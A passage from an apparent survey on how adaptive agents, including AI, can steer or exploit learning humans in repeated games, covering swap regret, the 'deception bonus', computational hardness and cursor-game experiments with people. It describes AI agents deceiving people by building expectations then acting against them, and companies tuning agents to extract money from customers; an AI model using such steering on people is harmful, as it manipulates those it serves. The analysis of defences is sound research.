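The agent plays Top half the time here, just as it would under a 50% commitment, but the timing is different. With a random mix, the agent plays Top as often as Bottom when the learner plays Right, so its gains and losses cancel out. Here, the agent plays all its Tops first, while the learner is playing Left, so they cause no losses.

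The learner gains 50 units in the first half, loses them in the next 50 rounds, and earns nothing after that. Its final total is 0, the same as if the agent had openly committed to the 50% mix. Committing to Top would have been equally good for the agent and would have earned the learner 0.1 per round. The learner has no regret, because neither Mid nor Right would have earned more than 0 over the whole game. Durmann and Kleber conclude from this example that mean-based learners are "predictable" rather than necessarily exploitable.

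Still, the learner would have earned 450 units more if it had played Mid in the rounds in which it played Right. Ordinary regret doesn't include this loss, but a stricter measure called swap regret does. If a learner keeps its swap regret low, the agent can't earn more than the Stackelberg value. The agent's extra income can also leave a learner worse off than it did here, as with the auction buyer, who lost half of what it would have kept at the lowest fixed price.

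### Steering the running totals

Deng and colleagues described the agent's general problem as steering a point through space. A mean-based learner's next action depends almost entirely on the differences between its running totals. With three actions, we need only two numbers, Left's lead over Right and Mid's lead over Right. We can plot them as a point on a map with three regions, one for each action the learner might play.

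Each round moves the point. In the example, Top adds 0.1 to Left's lead and takes 1 from Mid's, while Bottom takes 1 from Left's lead and adds 1 to Mid's. The point starts at (0, 0) and moves through the Left region to (50, −500). It then moves to the border with the Right region at (0, −450), crosses that region, and reaches the border with Mid at (−450, 0) as the game ends. The agent's income depends on how long the point spends in each region and what the agent plays there.

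When the AI keeps demanding 6 in the demand game, the person's tally shifts in the same way, crossing a single border from "demand 5" to "demand 4".

As long as the point stays in one region, only the proportions of the agent's moves matter, not their order, so the agent loses nothing by changing course only at the borders. Deng and colleagues also showed that the best route on the map gives the agent the highest payoff that any plan fixed in advance can guarantee against every mean-based learner. They conjectured that an optimal route either has no more straight stretches than the learner has actions or follows a loop that may get larger each time around. Finding the best route can be too hard for any practical computer, a problem that *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) examines.

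The map also shows why the length of the game matters. If the example continues past round 1,000 and the agent keeps playing Bottom, the point enters the Mid region and the agent loses 2 units per round. To do this again, the agent has to restore Left's lead by playing Top for 4,500 rounds, losing 2 units in each, and it can recover that loss only in a much longer game. If the game ends after 500 rounds instead, the agent has earned nothing. An AI therefore needs a fairly good idea of when the relationship will end to steer someone past the Stackelberg value, whereas an AI that holds out for 6 only needs the relationship to last long enough.

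### How the learner's speed matters

Under multiplicative weights, the step size η measures how fast the learner adapts. If one action's total payoff is 10 units ahead of another's, a learner with a step size of 0.01 plays the leading action only about 1.1 times as often as the other, while a learner with a step size of 0.5 plays it almost 150 times as often.

The effect of speed is clearest in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Because these games are constant-sum, a steering agent can't keep earning more than its Stackelberg value by a fixed amount per round, but it can collect a limited surplus whose size depends on η. *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* (Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis, 2024) found two sources of surplus against multiplicative weights. *No Coin Left Behind* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis,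 2026) showed that both also exist for a broad family of no-regret algorithms.

The agent can earn one kind of surplus by playing a fixed strategy that guarantees its usual payoff and gaining from the learner's mistakes until they stop. This surplus is proportional to 1/η, because a slower learner, with a smaller η, takes longer to abandon bad actions. If the learner has one good action and one bad one, and starts out choosing them equally often, the surplus totals about 0.69/η. This total hardly depends on how much the learner loses per mistake, because the learner abandons a more harmful action correspondingly sooner.

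Waiting earns nothing if all the learner's actions are equally good against the fixed strategy. For example, suppose a penalty kicker gains 1 unit if the goalkeeper dives the wrong way and loses 1 if the goalkeeper dives the right way. If the kicker chooses sides at random, both dives are equally good for the goalkeeper, so neither can be a mistake.

But the kicker can profit from the goalkeeper's adjustments by alternating sides. After a kick to the left, the goalkeeper leans a little to the left, so the next kick to the right has an expected gain of about η. The goalkeeper's totals are then level again, and the kicker can repeat the pattern. Over T kicks, the kicker gains about ηT/2, so this kind of surplus grows with the learner's speed. The table shows both kinds of surplus for games of 10,000 rounds.

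| Step size η | Surplus from waiting | Surplus from alternating |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 (slow) | 693 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 69 | 50 |
| 0.1 (fast) | 7 | 498 |

A learner that doesn't know which tactic it faces does best with a step size of roughly 1/√T, which is 0.01 here. At that step size, neither tactic earns the agent more than about 70 units, less than a hundredth of a unit per round.

In these games, a learner can hurt itself by learning either too slowly or too quickly. Under the Red King effect, a slow learner benefits because the other side concedes before the slow learner has changed its behavior. A steering agent that waits doesn't concede, so slow learning only prolongs the learner's mistakes.

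The loss from learning also depends on how the learner abandons bad actions. Multiplicative weights never quite stops playing them, so the loss keeps growing as the required precision increases. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis found that online gradient descent, another standard algorithm, drops bad actions completely after a limited time, and the loss then stops growing.

All of these calculations assume that the agent knows the payoffs and the learner's update rule. The basic versions also assume that the learner sees its payoffs exactly and never changes its step size. *Noise Shapes the Surplus* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) drops those last two assumptions, so the learner sees noisy payoffs and takes smaller steps over time. Under fairly general conditions, the surplus of an agent that only waits then stays below a fixed limit, however long the game lasts. But noise alone doesn't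 protect the learner, because an agent that alternates can still earn a growing surplus.

Uncertainty about the length of the game may protect the learner better. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis cite research on repeated contracts in which this uncertainty reduced the advantage of a changing contract over a fixed one.

### The deception bonus

*On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2026) measured the "deception bonus" in randomly generated games, since games built to make a point don't show how often a steering agent could beat open commitment in practice. The bonus is the most an agent can earn with any sequence of actions, minus what it would earn by openly committing to its best fixed strategy. The amount subtracted is the Stackelberg value multiplied by the number of rounds.

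The fixed strategy can be random, because Ahmadi and colleagues don't regard unpredictability as deception. A player can announce that it will toss a coin and then do so. By deception they mean creating an expectation and then acting against it, as a pool shark does by playing badly until somebody bets on the next game.

Their learner chooses the best response to everything the agent has done so far, like the person with the tally. In one of their games, the agent must plan ahead to do well against this learner, but deception adds almost nothing. The labels and the payoff of 10 in this version are for illustration.

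| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays Wait** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Agent plays Take** | 1, slightly more than 1 | 10, 0 |

Take always earns the agent more than Wait, so an agent that only predicts the learner's next move and responds to it plays Take every time. The learner settles on Left, and the agent earns 1 per round. An agent that alternates between Wait and Take gets the learner to play Right every second round, just when the agent plays Take, and averages 5. But an agent that openly commits to playing Wait slightly more than half the time also averages almost 5. Planning ahead therefore earns 4 more per round here than one-step prediction, but hardly more than open commitment.

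For the random games, Ahmadi and colleagues drew each payoff uniformly at random between −1 and 1. They varied the number of actions in 25-round games and the number of rounds in three-action games, running 500 trials for each data point. In general-sum games, where the two players' payoffs are independent of each other, the average bonus was consistently low. It was much larger in zero-sum games, where it also increased with the number of actions. In both kinds of game, the bonus grew roughly in proportion to the number of rounds.

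Ahmadi and colleagues suggest that general-sum games often contain actions that are good for both players, which leaves less to gain from deception. This is mildly reassuring about AI agents and their customers, because their interests usually overlap. But the results are averages over random payoffs, whereas a company chooses the prices and terms its agent offers. Ahmadi and colleagues also constructed games in which the bonus over open commitment is as large as one likes, and others in which it is zero because one of the learner's actions is best whatever the agent does.

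The large bonuses in zero-sum games don't contradict the theorem of Deng and colleagues, which rules out a lasting gain in constant-sum games only against no-regret learners. Assos and colleagues note that a learner that always best-responds to the record of past play isn't one.

Suppose a goalkeeper always dives to the side with the higher total, and to the left if the totals are equal. A kicker who knows this can kick to the other side and score every time. After 1,000 kicks, the goalkeeper has lost 1,000 units, but would have broken even against the same kicks by always diving left. Hartline proves that an opponent can do something similar to any learner that doesn't randomize. Multiplicative weights behaves like this goalkeeper when its step size is extremely large, so the deception bonus in zero-sum games is an extreme case of the surplus from alternating.

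A person's vulnerability therefore depends partly on how predictable they are. Someone who switches as soon as another option has a better record is easy to exploit, even in a purely competitive game. Someone who shifts gradually and sometimes varies their choices loses much less in such a game, but may still be vulnerable in games like the one with Left, Mid and Right.

### Who leads in the demand game

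None of these schemes can earn more than open commitment in the demand game, because the game's Stackelberg value, 6, is already the highest payoff in the table. The deception bonus there can't be positive, whatever learning rule the other side uses. The same is true of Chicken, where a driver who commits to going straight already gets the best payoff.

In these games, the AI and the person compete to be the leader. Foresight helps the AI become the leader by sticking to its choice while the person adapts. Open commitment would work even better for the AI if the person believed it, because they wouldn't need 25 rounds to find out that the AI won't give in.

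A 6-4 convention can last even after the person understands exactly what happened, but steering a learner past the Stackelberg value works only while the learner fails to notice a better move. In the 1,000-round example, the agent earned its 900 units only because the learner played Right when Mid would have been better. A learner that noticed this would have switched at once, ending the agent's gains.

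## Learners that resist exploitation and plans too hard to compute (2019–2026)

The agent in the 1,000-round example profits because the learner judges Mid by its record over the whole game, including 500 rounds from an earlier period. A learner that kept a separate record for the rounds in which it played Right would have detected the mistake. Deng and colleagues showed that, in the long run, a steering agent can't earn more from such a learner than it would by openly committing to a strategy. Even against a learner without this protection, the agent may be unable to compute a good plan, or may know too little about the learner to carry one out.

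### Regret for each action separately

Swap regret makes a finer comparison than ordinary regret. It is how much more the learner would have earned by replacing each action, wherever it was played, with its best substitute. Suppose the learner plays action bₜ in round t, and a rule π names a substitute for every action (which may be the action itself). Then

swap regret = the largest value, over all rules π, of Σₜ [ payoff of π(bₜ) in round t − payoff of bₜ in round t ]

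The learner in the 1,000-round example played only two of its three actions:

| Learner's action | Rounds | Earned | Best substitute | Substitute would have earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1–550 | 0 | None better | 0 |
| Right | 551–1,000 | 0 | Mid | 450 |

Its swap regret is therefore 450, or 0.45 per round, although its ordinary regret is zero.

By switching from Left to Right, the learner showed that it could tell the two periods apart. Low swap regret requires it to use that information fully. Hartline points out that such a learner starts a fresh record when it switches to Right. In that record, Mid is ahead after a single round in which the agent plays Bottom. If the learner then moved to Mid and the agent stuck to its plan, the agent would lose 2 units in almost every remaining round and finish about 900 units down instead of 900 up.

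In 2005 Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour showed how to build such a learner out of ordinary no-regret algorithms. It runs one algorithm per action, which acts as that action's adviser. Right's adviser weights each round by how likely the learner was to play Right, and recommends what to play instead. Suppose Left's adviser recommends Right, while the advisers for Right and Mid both recommend Mid. Following the advice from Left leads to Right and then to Mid, so the learner plays Mid. When the advisers recommend random mixtures, the learner looks for a mixture that stays the same when all their advice is applied to it.

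### Why the agent can't beat open commitment

The proof sorts the rounds by what the learner did.

1. Take all the rounds in which the learner played a particular action, say Right, and work out how often the agent played each of its own actions in those rounds.
2. If some other action would have been clearly better than Right against that mix, the learner could have gained by substituting it. A learner without swap regret has no such gains left, so Right was a best response to the mix, or very nearly.
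3. The agent's average income in those rounds is therefore about what it would get by openly committing to that mix. No commitment earns more than the Stackelberg value.
4. The same is true of the rounds in which the learner played Left or Mid, so the agent's average over the whole game can't exceed the Stackelberg value either.

In the 1,000-round example, the argument fails at step 2. The agent always played Bottom while the learner played Right, and the best response to Bottom is Mid.

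A real learner always has a little swap regret, and the agent can gain from it. In this game, the agent can gain at most 2 units for each unit of the learner's swap regret. It reached that limit against the mean-based learner, gaining 900 units from a swap regret of 450.

Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022), in *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games*, proved the converse. If some sequence of payoffs leaves a learner with a swap regret of R, there is a game in which a steering agent can earn R/2 more than its Stackelberg value. In this game, the agent's payoff is half of what the learner would have gained from the best substitution. An agent that openly commits to a strategy earns nothing, because the learner best-responds and no substitution would help, but an agent that replays the original sequence earns R/2. Low swap regret is therefore both necessary and sufficient for a learner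 to be safe in every game of this kind, although a learner without it may never meet a game in which it can be exploited.

### Protection can take a long time

The theorem is about the long run, and the long run can be very long. Hartline gives a bound for learners built on Blum and Mansour's plan. With k actions, payoffs that vary by at most h, and n rounds, a good version has an average swap regret of at most 2h√(k ln k / n). The game with Left, Mid and Right has k = 3 and h = 2:

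| Rounds | Swap regret per round, at most | Agent's gain per round over commitment, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| 10,000 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 100,000 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

These are worst cases, and a learner will often do better. But even over 1,000 rounds, under this guarantee the agent could still earn up to about half of what it earned from the unprotected learner.

Other games offer even less protection, because a small mistake by the learner can be worth a lot to the agent. Hartline's example works like an online shop that adds an optional extra to every order. The shop earns $1 each time the customer leaves the extra in, and removing it would save the customer one cent. The shop's Stackelberg value is zero, because a customer who always chooses the best response removes the extra. But a customer who never removes it has a regret of only one cent per order, and the shop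 earns $1 each time.

With only two actions, multiplicative weights has low swap regret as well as low regret. Suppose a customer follows it with a step size of 0.01 per dollar and starts by keeping the extra half the time. Over a long enough relationship, the customer will keep it about 6,900 times. That costs the customer $69 and brings the shop $6,900.

### When the learner has private information

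So far the agent has known what the learner wants, except in the auction example, where only the buyer knew whether the item was worth 1, 0.50 or 0.25 in a given round. Game theorists call this private information the buyer's type.

Mansour and colleagues found games in which the obvious defense, running a separate no-swap-regret learner for each type, fails. Each type responds well to the agent's average behavior in its own groups of rounds, but the groups differ from type to type. This lets the agent get some of the benefit of making a different commitment to each type, even though it never sees the types. Mansour and colleagues proved that the agent can't earn more than it would if it did see them, but in the auction that limit is the item's full value. A seller who knew the value in every round would charge exactly that and collect all 600 units, twice what the best fixed price brings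 in.

A stronger defense treats each whole plan as an action, such as bidding 0.50 when the item is worth at least 0.50 and nothing otherwise. Mansour and colleagues showed that a learner with low swap regret over such plans limits the agent to its Stackelberg value. But their algorithm has to track every plan, and there are a million plans with just ten possible bids and six types. They left open whether the learner needs a condition this strong.

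In *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2025) found that a weaker condition, low "profile swap regret", is both necessary and sufficient. To calculate this regret, we take the average record of how the two sides' behavior went together and try to explain it as a mix of situations, in each of which the agent followed a fixed strategy and the learner best-responded to it. The regret is what the learner still lost under the explanation most favorable to it.

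Computing this number from a record of play can be intractable, but Arunachaleswaran and colleagues designed an efficient algorithm that provably keeps it low. A learner using the algorithm is protected even if it cannot compute the number. The agent's total gain over commitment then grows at most with the square root of the number of rounds, so quadrupling the rounds only about doubles the limit on that gain. The result also covers games with several moves per round, such as bargaining with offers and counteroffers.

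However, the learner has to see what the agent does. If it sees only the reward each of its own options would have given, it needs the stronger condition on whole plans.

### A protected learner still gets the smaller share

None of this helps the person in the demand game. The theorem caps the AI's payoff at its Stackelberg value of 6, so a no-swap-regret learner still ends up demanding 4.

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues also prove that learners with low profile swap regret are Pareto-optimal. An earlier paper had shown the same for learners with low swap regret in ordinary games. A learning rule is Pareto-optimal if no other rule does at least as well for the learner whatever the steering agent's goal, and better for some goals. The learner may not know the agent's goal.

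This recommendation is weaker than it sounds. Someone who demands 5 in every round gets 5 from an AI that tries to maximize its income, because that AI will settle. They get nothing from an AI whose designers reward it for demanding 6 no matter what, because it never settles. The no-swap-regret learner gets 4 from either AI. Someone who is more than 80% sure of facing the first AI therefore does better, on average, by insisting on 5 and accepting the regret.

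### Plans that are too hard to compute

Even against an unprotected learner, a steering agent has to find a profitable sequence of actions. With three actions and 1,000 rounds, there are 3^1,000 possible sequences, too many to try, so the question is whether there is always a faster way to find a profitable one.

Assos and colleagues gave the first negative answer in 2024, for a learner that uses fictitious play, like the person with the tally. They assumed P ≠ NP, the widely believed but unproved conjecture that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. One such problem is finding a route that visits every city on a map exactly once and returns to the start. They turned maps into games in which the agent can earn the maximum in every round only if such a route exists. A fast method for finding nearly perfect plans would therefore also find routes. But the agent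 loses only one unit if it misses the route, and fictitious play isn't a no-regret rule, so the result didn't rule out good plans against better learners.

Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025), in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, removed both limitations. Their learner uses multiplicative weights, and the agent's shortfall grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Their proof starts from a version of the traveling salesman problem in which every distance is 1 or 2 and even finding a route close to the shortest is hard. The result holds for learners that adapt very slowly, though a learner that never adapts is easy to plan against.

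In 2026 *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, by Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, extended the result to mean-based learners in general. The paper builds a game from a network of points, some of them linked. Each point stands for a habit that the agent can establish in the learner and then profit from. In a version with convenient numbers, the agent spends 150 rounds raising a habit's running total from −100 to 50. The agent then earns 1 unit per round for 50 rounds while the total falls back to zero.

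The game also gives the learner another action, an alarm, for every link. If the agent has established two linked habits, their alarm has a total of 150, well above that of any habit, so the learner plays the alarm and the agent earns nothing. To earn as much as possible, the agent therefore has to find a large set of points with no links between them, which is another famously hard problem.

Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis let the agent randomize in every round, since randomizing makes open commitment much easier to plan. An agent that commits openly can quickly find its best mixture with linear programming. In the repeated game, randomizing could in principle let the agent work on many habits at once, a little at a time. They showed that this doesn't help, because any mixture that earns enough would reveal a large set of unlinked points.

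### What the hardness results leave open

These proofs are about the worst case. They use specially constructed games that get larger as the number of rounds grows, whereas the demand game has three actions per side however long it lasts. They also assume exact payoffs, and Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis leave open how much the payoffs can vary randomly before the argument fails. The shortfall in their proof is at most about 0.02 per round, in games where the agent's payoffs run from 0 to 1, so an agent might come fairly close to the best plan without contradicting the theorem.

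In several kinds of game, the agent can compute a good plan efficiently. In zero-sum games, it can play its best response to the learner's current mixture in every round. Its total payoff falls short of what the best possible plan would earn by no more than the bound on the learner's regret. Researchers have also found good plans for particular auctions and contracts, and for learners that remember only a few rounds.

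Overman (2026), in *Planning Against Learning in Rank-1 Games*, studied games one step more complicated than zero-sum games. In a rank-1 game, the two payoffs in each cell add up to a number for the row multiplied by a number for the column. An equilibrium is easy to find in these games, but Overman proved that planning against a learner can be hard even if the agent only has to choose one mixture of actions and stick to it. When each side has only two actions, there is always a best plan that changes course at most once.

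One of Overman's examples resembles a free trial. While the service is free, the customer gains 1 by using it and the company earns nothing. Later the company charges 1, which is what the service is worth to the customer. The customer starts out using it half the time and learns by a continuous version of multiplicative weights. With a step size of 0.04 and 100 rounds, the company earns the most, 55 units, by offering about 20 free rounds and then charging for the other 80. The best constant mixture of free and paid rounds earns 50. If the relationship lasts 50 rounds or fewer, a free trial doesn't increase the company's earnings.

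An agent can also do damage without the best plan. It can always compute its Stackelberg strategy quickly and repeat it, which is enough to get 6 in the demand game. M-FOS and the other shaping methods found profitable strategies by trial and error, with no guarantee that these were the best.

### Steering a stranger

An agent that doesn't know the learner's exact rule can still repeat its Stackelberg strategy, which works against nearly any no-regret learner, or use the two-stage plan from the 1,000-round example, which works against every mean-based learner.

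Steering a learner is harder if the agent doesn't know what the learner wants, because then it can't tell which commitment is best. It has to experiment, and a learner with a long record responds slowly to experiments. In 2023 William Brown, Jon Schneider and Kiran Vodrahalli found games in which the number of rounds an agent needs to find its Stackelberg strategy grows exponentially with the size of the game if the learner is mean-based, but much more slowly if the learner has no swap regret. No-swap-regret learning, which keeps the agent from earning more than its Stackelberg value, can therefore also help the agent reach that value.

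In 2025, Nivasini Ananthakrishnan, Yuval Dagan and Kunhe Yang set a more modest goal for their agent, which is to find a commitment that no small change would improve. The agent searches by making small changes to its past behavior. Under certain assumptions, the number of rounds it needs grows moderately with the size of the game but exponentially with the required precision.

Sometimes the agent knows the family that the learner's rule comes from. Alireza Masoumian and James Wright considered opponents whose next move depends only on the last few rounds. Their agent uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, and has to select a suitable model of the opponent's memory as it plays because it doesn't know how many rounds matter. Such families get large quickly as memory gets longer. The demand game has nine possible outcomes per round, so an opponent that remembers one round can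 be in nine situations, and one that remembers five can be in 59,049.

The task is much easier when the AI has to consider only a narrow family of learners. Suppose an AI has played 100 rounds at 5-5 with a person and has 100 rounds left. It knows that the person keeps a tally, but not whether the tally covers the last 20 rounds or all of them. If it covers only the last 20, the person will concede after the AI demands 6 for five rounds, and the AI will end up 70 units better off than if it had stayed at 5. If it covers every round, the AI would have to hold out for 25 rounds and would end up 50 units worse off. The AI can demand 6 for five rounds and return to 5 if the person doesn't concede, in which case it loses 25 units. This test is worth trying if there is more than a 26% chance that the tally covers only the last 20 rounds.

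### Which kind of learner people resemble

People's regret is hard to measure because it depends on what they want. Suppose an advertiser wins 60% of its auctions and pays an average of 30 cents per auction. A higher bid would have won 80% for an average of 50 cents, and a lower bid would have won 30% for an average of 10 cents. The advertiser has no regret if a win is worth between 67 cents and $1 to it. If a win is worth $2, the advertiser has missed out on an average of 20 cents per auction. A 2015 method by Denis Nekipelov and colleagues, which Hartline describes, finds the combinations of value and regret that fit the bidding record. A natural guess for the advertiser's value is then the one that implies the least regret.

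In 2017, Noam Nisan and Gali Noti applied a related method to several laboratory experiments with people. They assumed that values implying less regret were more likely, and their predictions beat those of classical models. This suggests that low regret describes people's behavior in such games reasonably well. Online advertising data is weaker evidence about people because, as Hartline notes, the bids move in cycles and appear to come from algorithms.

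But low regret doesn't show that people are hard to exploit. The learner that gave up 900 units in the 1,000-round example had no regret. A better test would have people play a game with at least three options against an agent that changes its behavior partway through, and measure how much they would have gained by replacing every choice of one option with another. With only two options, such as accepting or declining an offer, low regret implies low swap regret. An agent that can add options may therefore be better able to exploit someone.

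Both measures can also mislead when the other side reacts. Someone who cooperates with a tit-for-tat player for 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma earns 300 points. Defecting against the same 100 cooperative moves would have earned 500, so the regret is 200, even though the tit-for-tat player would have stopped cooperating after the first defection. In the experiment by Hilbe and colleagues, the students who played the generous programs cooperated in 68% of rounds. Each cooperative move forgoes at least 1 point, so their regret was at least 0.68 points per round, yet they would have earned more by cooperating more often.

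Forgetting old rounds may protect people more than careful accounting does. Suppose the learner in the 1,000-round example remembers only the last 20 rounds. After the agent switches to Bottom, this learner plays Left for two more rounds and Right for eight. By then, Mid has done as well as Right over the rounds the learner remembers. The agent earns 16 units instead of 900. Repeating the trick would mean playing Top for 19 rounds and losing 2 units in each, so the agent can profit only once, just before the game ends.

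A forgetful learner isn't safe in every game. Its choices are easy to predict, so an opponent can exploit it in a purely competitive game, as the kicker exploited the goalkeeper. In the demand game, its short memory makes it easier to steer.

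## Machines that steered people in experiments (2020–2026)

Theory can show which learners a machine could steer, but not how people respond when a machine adapts to them. A few research groups have tested this by having people play games against such machines. The most useful tests kept the game the same and changed only how the machine adapted.

Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, recruited people online for a task that took 10 to 14 minutes. (A version appeared in *Scientific Reports* in 2025.) Each participant moved a cursor left or right to try to keep a black bar on the screen as small as possible. The bar's height depended on the cursor and on a number that a machine chose at the same time. Participants could not see this number.

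Let h be the position of the cursor, from −1 at the left edge of the window to 1 at the right edge, and let m be the machine's number. The bar showed the person's cost, or rather its square root, which makes small differences easier to see:

person's cost = ½h² + (7/30)m² − ⅓hm + (2/15)h − (22/75)m + 12/125

The machine had a cost of its own:

machine's cost = ½m² + h² − hm

The person's cost is lowest at h = 0.1 and m = 0.7, while the machine's is lowest at h = 0 and m = 0, so their interests only partly conflict.

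### A faster machine helped the person

In the first experiment, the machine updated its number 60 times a second, each time moving it some fraction of the way toward its best response to the cursor. Chasnov and colleagues tested seven fractions, from 0 to 1, on each of 20 people. With a fraction of 0, the number stayed at −0.2. At 0.003, the machine took about four seconds to close half the gap to its best response, and at 0.1 it took about a tenth of a second. At 1, it jumped there immediately.

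The cost functions predict where people should end up at the two extremes of machine speed. The machine's cost changes at the rate m − h as m increases, so it is lowest at m = h. A very fast machine therefore copies the cursor.

If m stays fixed, the person's cost changes with h at the rate h − m/3 + 2/15, so the cursor's best position is h = m/3 − 2/15. Both sides are at their best response only when h and m are both −0.2. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, the point where neither side can gain by moving alone.

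Now suppose that m follows the cursor. The person is then choosing both numbers at once, and replacing m with h in the first formula gives

person's cost = 0.4h² − 0.16h + 0.096

If the machine best-responds, the person's cost is lowest at h = 0.2, the value the person would choose as Stackelberg leader. The cost there is 0.080, compared with 0.144 at the Nash equilibrium, and the bar is about a quarter shorter.

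People reached both points. Their average position was statistically indistinguishable from −0.2 when the machine never moved and from 0.2 when it copied them. Between these extremes, their average position shifted from −0.2 toward 0.2 as the machine's speed increased. Compared with never moving, responding instantly left the machine's predicted cost at 0.020 but reduced the person's cost by 44%.

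Zrnic and colleagues had predicted that the slower side would lead, and here the person did so without planning. Someone who nudges the cursor, waits for the bar to settle and keeps the change if the bar got shorter will drift toward 0.2, because the machine has already reacted by the time they judge the result. If they instead worked out the best move against the machine's present number, they would end up at −0.2. Chasnov and colleagues point out that if both players follow the slope of their own cost function, changing their speeds doesn't change where they can come to rest. The person's advantage therefore depends on judging each move after the machine has reacted to it.

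### Two ways of looking further ahead

The other two experiments used 20 new people each and gave the machine a response rule, m = L × h. The machine started by copying the person (L = 1) and revised the rule after each of ten pairs of 20-second trials. In both experiments it responded to the cursor instantly and revised its rule equally often, but what it took into account in those revisions differed. This makes the two experiments a cleaner test of foresight than most of the evidence from trained algorithms.

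In the second experiment, the machine modeled the person by adding a small constant to its number in one trial of each pair and measuring how far the person moved in response. It then adopted the best rule against someone who always responded that way.

This raised the machine's cost, starting with the first revision. At L = 1, the person should move left by 0.2 for every 1 that the machine's number moves right. The best rule against a person who keeps responding along that line is L ≈ 1.17, which would lower the machine's cost slightly, from 0.0200 to 0.0195. But the new rule changes how the cursor affects the bar, so the person's best position moves from 0.20 to 0.24 and the machine's cost rises to about 0.031. Later revisions repeat the mistake until L settles at about 1.35, where the machine's cost is more than twice its starting value.

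The participants behaved much as this calculation predicts. The final response rules on both sides were statistically indistinguishable from the predicted ones, although the cursor positions stopped somewhat short of the predictions. The machine accurately estimated how the person responded to its current rule, but it needed estimates of how the person would respond to a different one. The clever agents in the bargaining models have the same limited kind of foresight.

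The machine in the third experiment had no model of the person. It used one value of L in the first trial of each pair and a slightly different one in the second. After each pair, it compared its costs in the two trials and moved L toward the value that had given the lower cost. Since people had time to adjust during each trial, the comparison included the effect of their adjustment.

This procedure should lead to L = 5/11. Under that rule, the person's cost is about 0.096 + 0.4h², which is lowest at h = 0, where the machine's cost is also lowest. If m stayed at 0, the person could shorten the bar by moving the cursor left. But under the rule, m moves left too, which cancels that gain, so the bar grows whichever way the person moves.

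The table gives the predicted outcomes for all three experiments, including both extremes of the first.

| Machine's behavior | h | m | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never moves | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Copies the cursor | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Models the person's current responses | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Revises its rule by results | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.096 | 0.000 |

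People started the third experiment near 0.2 and ended it near 0, and the machine's final cost was not significantly above its minimum. The machine may still have stopped slightly short of that minimum, since its final rule differed significantly from 5/11 and the tests for a remaining gap between the two sides' actions gave p-values of 0.06 and 0.07. The reported test statistics for this experiment fit a sample of about ten people rather than 20, so a larger sample might well have confirmed the gap.

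Chasnov and colleagues repeated the experiment with a machine that started at L = 0, with nine different ideal points for the machine, and with cost functions of another shape. People moved toward the machine's ideal point each time, so the main result doesn't depend on a single sample.

In this game, the people it steered did worse than when they led against a merely fast machine, with a predicted cost of 0.096 instead of 0.080. But they did better than against a machine that never moved.

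The machine also did better than if it had openly committed to a single number. The best such commitment, m = −0.08, leaves it with a cost of 0.016, and randomizing would increase that cost. It reached a cost of nearly zero because its number depended on the person's, as an extortioner's moves depend on the other player's in the prisoner's dilemma. In the 1,000-round example, the agent gained because the learner had overlooked a better move. Here the person had no better move to discover, and the machine could have announced its rule without losing anything.

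People also had little reason to suspect that something was wrong. After these experiments and the ones with other cost functions, 120 participants rated their success on a scale from −10 (perfect) to 10 (failure), and the median rating was −6. The published figures don't separate the people whom the machine steered from the rest, but the task looked the same in every version.

### When seeing more makes people worse leaders

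Most of the same research group then tested whether the person's advantage against a fast machine depends on what the screen shows, in *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (Isa, Wu and colleagues, 2024). They used similar games and five speeds of AI adaptation, with 30 people in each version. In the most complex version, people moved the cursor horizontally and vertically, and the AI controlled two numbers.

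One display worked like the bar, with a circle that grew or shrank with the person's current cost. As the AI got faster, people again moved from near the Nash equilibrium to near the point they would choose as leader. The second display surrounded the cursor with a 7 × 7 grid of dots, in which lighter dots marked lower-cost positions. People who saw this grid ended up closer to the Nash equilibrium than those who saw only the circle. At the middle speed, their cost rose instead of falling.

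The map accurately showed the cost of each position, assuming the AI's numbers stayed the same. That was nearly the right information against a slow AI, but with a fast AI, the light patch changed as the person moved toward it. Isa and colleagues suggest that people relied on the map when they couldn't anticipate the AI's reactions and on the color under the cursor when they could. People who had only the circle had no map to rely on, so they had to judge each move by what happened next.

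The size of this effect is uncertain because the two displays also ran at different rates. Isa and colleagues recorded 60 samples a second with the circle and 24 with the map. If the AI updated once per sample, as their algorithm indicates, the same speed setting made it two and a half times slower with the map. At the middle setting, the AI would have taken 2.9 seconds to close half the gap to its best response with the map, compared with 1.2 seconds with the circle. A slower AI would by itself move people toward the Nash equilibrium, so the map may account for only part of the effect.

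The AI's own cost followed a U-shape, highest at the slowest and fastest speeds and, with the circle, close to its minimum at the middle speed. This is because the AI's ideal point lies halfway between the Nash equilibrium and the outcome the person would choose as leader, and an AI of intermediate speed happened to stop people near that point. Other games won't have this layout, but a company that can set its agent's speed could look for a favorable speed by trial and error, without modeling its customers.

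### Adversaries trained on simulated people

In the cursor experiments, the machine had a formula for what it was trying to minimize, and the person was easy to measure. In many other settings a machine would need to practice first, and a company can't return its customers to their starting state after each attempt. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (2020), used simulated people for practice. They trained a recurrent neural network to imitate human choices, trained an adversary against that network, and then tested the adversary on real participants.

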